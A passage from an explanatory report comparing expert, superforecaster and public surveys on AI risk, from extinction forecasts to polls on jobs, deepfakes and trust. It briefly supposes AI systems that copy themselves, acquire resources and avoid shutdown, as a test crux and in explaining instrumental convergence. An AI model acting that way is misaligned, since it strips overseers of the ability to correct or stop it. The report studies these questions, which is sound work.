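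Forecasters within each group also differed widely, which the medians don't show. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. A reply in the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* confirmed that the standard deviation of these answers was 2.6 percentage points. For it to be that large, the mean answer must have been at least about 0.07%, hundreds of times the median, and at least one superforecaster must have answered above 2%.

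### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The tournament showed that the groups disagreed, but not why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of the people who disagreed back together for an **adversarial collaboration**, a joint project in which opponents look for evidence that would change their minds. The Institute published the full report in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

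The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions among 22 participants. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the eleven "sceptical" ones were mainly superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast was a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. The Institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of that gap doesn't describe experts and forecasters in general.

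Participants had to find **cruxes**, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. For example, a sceptic might become much more worried if independent testers found an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, while a concerned participant might become less worried if they found no such system. A few such tests could nearly settle the dispute if it were only about the next few years of progress.

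None of the cruxes came close. One of the best, the participants expected, would close the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other by the end of the project. The Institute considered several explanations:

- *The participants hadn't engaged with the opposing arguments or had misunderstood them.* The evidence was against this.
- *They expected different things before 2030.* The evidence was against this too.
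- *They expected different things in the longer run.* The evidence supported this.
- *They had different views of the world that went beyond AI.* The evidence also supported this.

If the last two explanations are right, the disagreement will be hard to resolve in time to be useful. Someone who thinks societies usually adapt to new technology can accept almost any result from an AI laboratory and still expect people to cope, while someone who thinks humans have never faced a more capable rival won't be much reassured by a few years without serious harm. But the project had only 22 volunteers and lasted only weeks, and people who defended a position throughout a tournament may be slower to abandon it than people who have never stated one in public.

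The groups' forecasts were much closer on a different question, about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time. The Institute counted extinction, a major decline in population, or very low self-reported well-being as severe effects. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe within that period.

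The second question allowed for milder harms as well as more time, so this result is easy to overstate. A 30% chance over a thousand years, spread evenly, is about 3.5% per century, roughly twenty times the rate implied by the sceptics' 0.12% for the years up to 2100. The sceptics may have expected later centuries to be much more dangerous, or they may have been thinking mostly of humanity living miserably rather than dying out. To tell which, the Institute would have had to change the deadline and the definition separately.

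Still, the result suggests that many of the sceptics thought dangerous AI was possible. If they think the danger is centuries away, they can reasonably leave most of the work to people who will understand the technology better. The concerned group can't wait for those people, because they forecast a one-in-five chance that it will be too late.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Institute now runs a larger, monthly survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and other experts, and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public.

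The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a recent round of forecasts that began on 20 April 2026. Participants forecast when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert thought this was as likely as not to happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

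The Institute defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

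In this round, superforecasters expected AI to advance slightly faster than the experts did. In 2022, they had given much lower estimates of catastrophe than the specialists. If the same pattern held among the people who took part in the tournament, slow expected progress couldn't be the main reason for the superforecasters' optimism. Their optimism would have to come from what they think happens after AI becomes powerful, which fits the adversarial collaboration. But the two expert groups had different members, and the 2026 questions described here don't mention catastrophe, so superforecasters' estimates of danger may have risen too.

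Survey answers are easy to misreport, and the Institute initially misreported one from this panel. It had asked its experts what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, from slow progress to rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose it, but the Institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

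The share of votes an expert expects a scenario to receive can be far from the probability the expert gives it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to vote for that scenario if it happens and 15% if progress is slower. The expected share is then 23% (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 15).

### AI Impacts and the people who publish AI research

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those in the 2022 survey, so the organisers could track changes.

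Each participant saw one of three questions about the worst outcomes. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline:

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
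| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The probability in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because losing control of an advanced AI system that then destroys people is only one way an AI advance could destroy them. Each person answered only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But as a group, researchers gave the narrower event a higher probability, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

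The lack of a deadline seems to have mattered little, since limiting the period to 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points. Most researchers who fear such an outcome may expect it this century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

The mean of 16% is far above the median of 5%, the middle researcher's answer, because the most worried minority gave very high answers. If the lower half of the 1,321 respondents averaged 2%, for instance, the upper half would have averaged about 30%. News reports sometimes confuse the two figures. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, for example, gives 5% as the mean.

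The word "disempowerment", which headlines about extinction leave out, makes the question broader still. Someone who thinks humans will survive but permanently lose control of their future could answer 30% while putting the chance of extinction at 1%.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI able to outperform humans at everything were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

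### What changed by the end of 2024

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The organisers invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

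The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small increase takes the share who say 10% or more past one half. When AI Impacts pooled its three versions of the question in 2024, that share was 51%. About a quarter of the researchers (26%) gave at least 25%.

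The same survey shows how much wording can affect the answers. Researchers' combined estimate for an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their estimate for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 56 years apart. Portfolio says that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Since researchers' answers about when AI will be able to do people's jobs, including their own, are this inconsistent, their estimates of extinction risk should also be given wide margins of error.

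Researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control populations; inequality grows | 69 to 72% |
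| Very powerful AI systems have the wrong goals | 46% |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Deepfakes also came first in 2023, at 86%. The ranking counts how many people reported at least "substantial" concern about each risk, so "substantial" concern about false information counts the same as "extreme" concern about an AI catastrophe. This favours harms that nearly everyone accepts over harms that divide people, since researchers who consider a runaway AI impossible will report no concern about it, however much it frightens their colleagues. The ranking therefore doesn't show that researchers think present harms are worse than distant catastrophes.

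The thirty-year period can't fully explain why catastrophe ranks low. It runs to about 2054, twelve years after the date by which these researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. Many of them seem to believe that very powerful AI could arrive within that time, but that the risk of it going badly wrong deserves less concern than fake videos. Some probably think the danger is small, and others may think that harms already visible should come first.

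The researchers also had mixed views on what should be done about AI. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

### How much weight the AI Impacts figures can bear

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that the extinction question itself promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The complaint has some merit, because people who have never considered the subject must still enter a number, and they may enter 5% to mean "unlikely". They might also give a sizable percentage if asked about the chance that AI would end poverty.

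But the concern ratings are evidence against the broader charge that the survey steered respondents towards apocalyptic answers. When asked about AI with the wrong goals, more than half did not rate it a substantial concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the survey's leader argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

The low response rate is more troubling. Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't answer. If the non-respondents were much less worried than the respondents, the median for the whole group could be well below 10%. If they didn't answer because they were busy building powerful systems, their views might differ in either direction. The survey also reaches only people who publish. Portfolio notes that it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have published less at these conferences in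 recent years.

Interviews give some idea of what people from those companies think, but not how common their views are. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, covers a series of videos with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, found the speakers through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented.

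Researchers who publish on machine learning know how AI systems work, which helps with questions about capability. But an extinction forecast also depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond, and nobody has tested whether machine learning expertise helps predict that.

### Other questions, other samples

An **open-ended question** lets people name their own concerns instead of rating a list. According to Portfolio, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This appears at first to contradict the median estimate of 10%.

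When a survey asks AI researchers for their main concern, each person gives one answer, so all the concerns divide the responses between them. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still answer "misinformation". The question measures what comes to mind first, which is useful for judging what the profession talks about and thinks it should work on. If only 3% name extinction, few researchers organise their thinking around it, but the other 97% may still consider it possible. Finding out would require asking them for a probability.

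A third kind of answer rates how plausible a risk is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a small survey of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. Asked about a self-improving AI system posing a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Together they make up nearly two-thirds of respondents, but "somewhat plausible" could mean a 2% chance to one person and 40% to another, and a major risk to humanity doesn't have to end in disaster. Most respondents thought the larger dangers came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society.

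Who is asked can affect the answer more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% median among researchers in the original survey. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the audience, though these other changes alone seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

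Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for reasons behind the disagreement instead of collecting more probability estimates. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimates Field set out to explain range from near zero, given by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

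Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas, their objections to them and their reactions to arguments. The answers fell into two broad outlooks, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may be unable to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of **instrumental convergence**, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

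That pattern has at least two explanations. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, in which case some of the disagreement comes from ignorance and more reading would reduce it. Or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read the arguments. Field's survey was taken at a single time, so it can't show which explanation is right. The adversarial collaboration counts somewhat against the first, because its sceptics spent weeks considering the arguments and remained sceptical.

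### Why the Delphi probabilities are so much higher

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues compare their results with the tournament's and point to the different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, roughly 800 times their own threshold of one million, so the comparison depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls as disasters get larger.

The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities can be compared with the tournament's forecasts under the simplifying assumption that it referred only to deaths. If the probability fell to a quarter with every tenfold rise in deaths, the panel's figure would imply about a 0.4% chance of a disaster at the tournament's scale, close to the experts' 0.35%. If it fell to a tenth each time, the chance would be about 0.03%, near the superforecasters' 0.01%. If it only halved, the chance would be almost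 3%, and the panel would be far more pessimistic than either group. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in definitions could therefore explain nearly all of the gap or less than half of it. No study has asked the same people about both thresholds.

Several other differences help explain why the Delphi panel's figures are higher than the tournament's. The panel could count $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Its published figures are means, while the tournament's are medians, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey the same answers had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The tournament participants made their forecasts in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the panel answered in late 2025. However, the tournament asked about all AI disasters together and allowed eight years for one to happen, which should have made its figures higher.

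So wording probably explains much of the gap between the panel and the tournament. Who answered also matters. The clearest evidence is that experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed even though they saw the same definitions and deadlines and could hear each other's arguments. Part of that difference may come from how people join each group, since worry can lead someone to study AI risk, while a habit of betting on the status quo can make someone a successful forecaster.

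The remaining disagreement is about what the world is like. It persisted in the adversarial collaboration even though participants considered the same question and argued for weeks. Most of it concerned what would happen after 2030, so participants could watch the same events for the rest of the decade and still disagree almost as much. Values should not affect a probability, but they do affect ratings of concern, which is one reason a researcher's top worry can't be treated as a forecast.

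A future survey could easily separate these causes by asking specialists and superforecasters for the probability that AI kills at least 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 800 million people by the same date, with a separate question about money. If the two groups gave similar answers for 1 million deaths and differed only at 800 million, they would agree about ordinary disasters but disagree about whether AI can cause an unprecedented one.

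## What the public worries about

Job loss was Americans' most common fear about AI in the survey Anthropic commissioned in late 2025. About four months later, the polling company that had supplied Anthropic's respondents asked a new sample from its panel to rate fifteen possible results of AI, and job loss came eleventh. Some people may have changed their minds, but the questions also differed.

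Some pollsters let people mark harms on a list, some ask them to rate every item, some ask whether AI will help or hurt, and some allow only one answer. Most of these questions measure how worried people are rather than how likely or severe they think the harms are.

### Flagging harms on a list

In Anthropic's survey, run by the polling company YouGov, people aged 16 and over could flag as many of 20 harms as they liked, and they rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (people relying on AI until they can't think for themselves) worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. The other 17 harms each worried at least a quarter of respondents, but not a majority.

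Anthropic counted everyone who answered 2 or higher as worried, and 2 meant only "somewhat worried". The 64% therefore shows how widespread the worry is but reveals little about its strength.

Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic points out that the most common fears all had precedents in older technology: automation had already eliminated jobs, smartphones had made people dependent on them, and social media had spread falsehoods. A takeover by machines has no precedent, which may make it harder to worry about.

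Respondents who worried about dependency on AI were less likely to depend on it themselves. About a fifth of the 56% who worried said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of the other 44%. So roughly 11% of all respondents were both worried and dependent, while 15% were dependent but not worried. People who find AI useful may not mind relying on it, or those who worry may be avoiding it.

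Anthropic sells AI models and campaigns for particular rules on AI, so it has an interest in what the public fears about AI and wants done about it. YouGov's fieldwork and the weighting to census figures limit how much that interest could affect who answered. But a sponsor can still influence the results by choosing which 20 harms to list and which answers count as "worried".

### Rating every item

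In its own survey, YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April. Each person rated ten of the fifteen results, picked at random. These are some of the answers:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
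| Erosion of privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Criminal activities | 39% | 69% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 65% |

Counting people who are "somewhat concerned" moves job loss from eleventh to eighth and propaganda from third to joint tenth. It also cuts deepfakes' lead over job loss from 18 points to 5. Anthropic's low bar for concern may therefore have raised job loss in its ranking, but that can't be the whole explanation, because job loss doesn't come first in either column. The word "personally" in Anthropic's question may also have raised it, since losing a job affects a household more directly than a deepfake of a politician does.

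Small differences in this table mean little, because only about 730 people rated each item and the margin of error is nearly 5 points. Job loss and weapons are effectively tied.

People are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to worry about their own. In YouGov's survey, 64% of all respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among people with jobs, 41% expected cuts in their own industry and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Only 2% of respondents said they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found a wider gap, with 70% expecting fewer job opportunities but only 30% of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

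Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out themselves. She may be right, but expecting fewer jobs overall is also consistent with not fearing for one's own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would still keep theirs.

### The public compared with AI experts

Polls of the public and surveys of specialists seldom use the same questions. An exception is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts had written for or presented at one of 21 conferences, on subjects from technical research to business and ethics. The shares who were "extremely" or "very" concerned included these:

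| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts and the public agree about inaccurate information and bias, so it is hard to argue that experts in general overlook present harms. They disagree about jobs, partly because they predict different effects. Asked about the next 20 years, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

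Different expectations don't fully explain why experts and the public differ in their concern about job loss. Since 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs and only 25% were highly concerned about job loss, at least 14% expected losses without being highly concerned. They may think people will find other work, or they may be thinking of their own prospects. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The experts weren't more optimistic about every occupation, however. For truck drivers, 62% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

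Pew's discussion covers three other concerns: impersonation, misuse of personal data and people not understanding what AI can do. All seven concerns are near-term. The questions didn't cover long-term risks such as weapons, loss of control or extinction, so the results can't show how much people worry about those, or whether experts worry more than the public does.

The expert percentages also describe only the people who answered, because Pew didn't weight them. No reliable count exists of who works in AI. Women in the expert sample were far more worried than men about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, so a higher share of women would have raised all three figures. The job figure depends less on the sample's gender mix, because men and women gave similar answers.

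Since 2024, the public has become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June expected fewer jobs, up from 64%. Quinnipiac found 70%, up from 56% a year earlier. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, puts the share at 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Gallup asked about ten years and Pew about twenty, but if people were thinking carefully about dates, the longer period should have produced the higher share. The rise within each survey series is therefore better evidence than the difference between them.

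### Will AI help or hurt?

Some pollsters ask what effect people expect AI to have, rather than how much they worry about it. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults how AI would affect various parts of life over the next ten years. In June and July, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs, 51% on the accuracy of online news and 48% on the environment. In an earlier round, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research.

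*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll with the same order at the top, in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Privacy may rank high when polls ask what AI hurts because people can expect a loss without being much troubled by it. Someone who gave up on online privacy years ago can say that AI will make it worse and still worry more about work.

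Poll results also depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Another 39% said it does more harm, and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac's March poll reported no such middle answer, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% said more good. A larger share chose "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll, but the gap between harm and good was wider in Gallup's, at 30 points compared with 21. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, so the middle option may not account for the whole difference.

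### Choosing one answer

When people can name only one concern, a poll's results depend much more on which other concerns are listed. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss.

Two of those three answers are about electricity, and together they took 53%. If the poll had combined them, electricity would probably have ranked first by a wide margin. If it had split job loss into "losing my own job" and "my children not finding work", each half might have ranked far down the list.

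Draeger's article doesn't give the question's wording or the remaining answers. But it also reports answers from the same poll about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and whether people would accept one if it raised their bills. If respondents had just answered those questions, electricity would have been fresh in their minds.

Annenberg had people rate harms separately, and the results were different. In February and March, around the time of the Politico poll, only 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, and 26% weren't sure. The 38% was 20 points lower than the share who expected harm to jobs when Annenberg asked in the summer. Electricity bills can be the most common choice for biggest concern even when more people expect a different harm.

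The results for job loss alone show how much depends on the format:

| Survey | What people answered | Result for job loss | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Which harms concern you, and how much? | 64% at least somewhat worried | 1st of 20 |
| YouGov | How concerned are you about each? | 45% very concerned | 11th of 15 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Will the effect be positive or negative? | 58% negative | 3rd of 13 |
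| Politico, in Draeger | Which is your biggest concern? | 21% | Behind electricity costs and blackouts |

When Anthropic asked about hopes, people picked their top three from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these percentages with those for fears, where people could select as many as they liked. Asking people to pick their top three fears would have shown which ones mattered most to them.

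Headlines can also obscure what a poll compared. The title of *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), continues "than other threats". But the poll compared AI with other industries, so it doesn't show that people worry more about AI's environmental damage than about its other harms.

People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and this ordering holds across survey formats. Anthropic's respondents flagged misuse more often. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried that people would use them to harm others. When Quinnipiac made people choose between the two later that month, 52% picked humans using AI and 33% picked autonomous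 AI agents. The Delphi panel's most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was also a form of misuse.

### Extinction: many are concerned, few put it first

Few lists of AI harms include extinction, but pollsters now ask about it directly. In spring 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and another 27% were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll found much more concern six months later. Its second 2026 release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

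The total therefore rose from 45% to 73% in six months, but the polls differed too much for that rise to measure the growth in public fear. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, a weaker claim than YouGov's end of the human race, so more people can agree with it. YouGov also offered "not sure" in an online form, and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer. Leaving out the undecided narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20. The rest could come from the wording or from real change. Some real change is plausible because Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents.

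In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) writes about a Politico poll from the same month, in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. That is weak evidence that they are terrified, because people can accept that an asteroid could destroy humanity without ever thinking about asteroids.

Believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether voters call it a leading political issue. In a June poll of 3,008 registered voters by the political magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Since 25% thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. That is about one in thirteen of those who expected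 extinction, hardly more than the rate among all voters.

It is still too strong to say that voters don't care, because each can choose only two issues and may pick rent and health care. The question about extinction also appears to have set no time limit, and someone who expects extinction in 300 years has no reason to vote on it now. Others may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the AP-NORC poll described below, worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, then said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading.

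Many people who say "likely" may also not quite mean it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Since their answers have no consequences, respondents may be expressing a mood more than making a forecast. The AI researchers' 10% has a similar weakness, though they were at least asked for a number.

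Open-ended questions are an even harder test of concern about AI, because people have to think of AI themselves. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans in December 2025 to name the problems facing the country and the world. AI wasn't among the ten most common answers, which ranged from immigration (44%) to taxes (13%). Unemployment and jobs made the list with 14%, and some of the people who gave that answer may have had AI in mind.

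By contrast, people rated a supposedly distant risk and a near-term one about equally when they didn't have to choose between them. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* covers a newer AP-NORC poll, taken as the 2026 midterm elections approached. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

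### Age, gender and party

Pew has asked the same general question since 2021, which makes it possible to follow each age group. These are the shares who said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
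| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Overall concern hasn't changed since 2023, but only because a 13-point rise among the youngest adults offset a 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's polling, the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Young people's worries also differ from older people's. In Annenberg's survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those over 65. The gap was smaller for jobs (69% and 50%) and smallest for privacy (72% and 64%). In an Economist poll in May, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older adults to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on, and more likely to think it would bring economic gains for everyone. Both could happen, and people at the start of a career have more to gain or lose from either.

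Women are more worried than men in most of these surveys, though the gap depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI in general. When Pew asked about particular harms, men and women in the general public differed little on most of them. The clearest exception was loss of human connection, with 63% of women and 52% of men highly concerned.

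Most Democrats and Republicans worry about AI, but Democrats worry more intensely, so the gap between the parties is wider when a poll counts only strong concern. In Anthropic's survey, which counted even mild worry, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss. In Quinnipiac's poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

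### Exposure, familiarity and trust

People whose work AI can do may worry more about losing their jobs. Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more with what AI can do, were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. But Quinnipiac found that white-collar workers (71%) and blue-collar workers (73%) were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities. Exposure to AI may affect how much people worry about losses that most workers in both groups expect.

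The link between familiarity with AI and worry about it is harder to interpret because the surveys conflict. In Anthropic's data, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. In a March Economist poll by YouGov (2026), about 60% of people who had never used AI expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all respondents. Anthropic suggests that using AI may reduce worry by building useful skills or revealing AI's limitations.

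Annenberg's results make that explanation doubtful, at least for jobs. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (29% against 54%), but the two groups were almost equally likely to expect a negative effect on jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%). Among those who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users worried about losing work to AI, a gap well within the margin of error. Using AI seems to go with a better opinion of it overall, but not with much difference in what people expect it to do to work or privacy.

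In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, while attitudes became more negative. The experts Pew surveyed presumably know more than these respondents, but they are far more positive about AI.

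None of these comparisons establishes cause and effect. People who dislike AI may avoid using it, and people who are already frightened may read more about it. The 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home also tend to be young, male, urban and employed, and Anthropic concedes that their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people as they start using AI, or randomly assign some people to use it.

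Trust is low almost everywhere. Only 15% of Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents in September had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Among young adults Gallup surveyed, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and their view of AI worsened. Distrust could make every harm on a list seem more likely, because nearly all of them depend on a company or government failing to prevent them. Distrust could also help explain why people fear misuse more than rogue machines.

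But distrust can't easily explain why the public and the experts disagree about jobs. In Pew's surveys, similar shares of the public (59%) and the experts (55%) had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet the public was more than twice as likely to be highly concerned about job loss.

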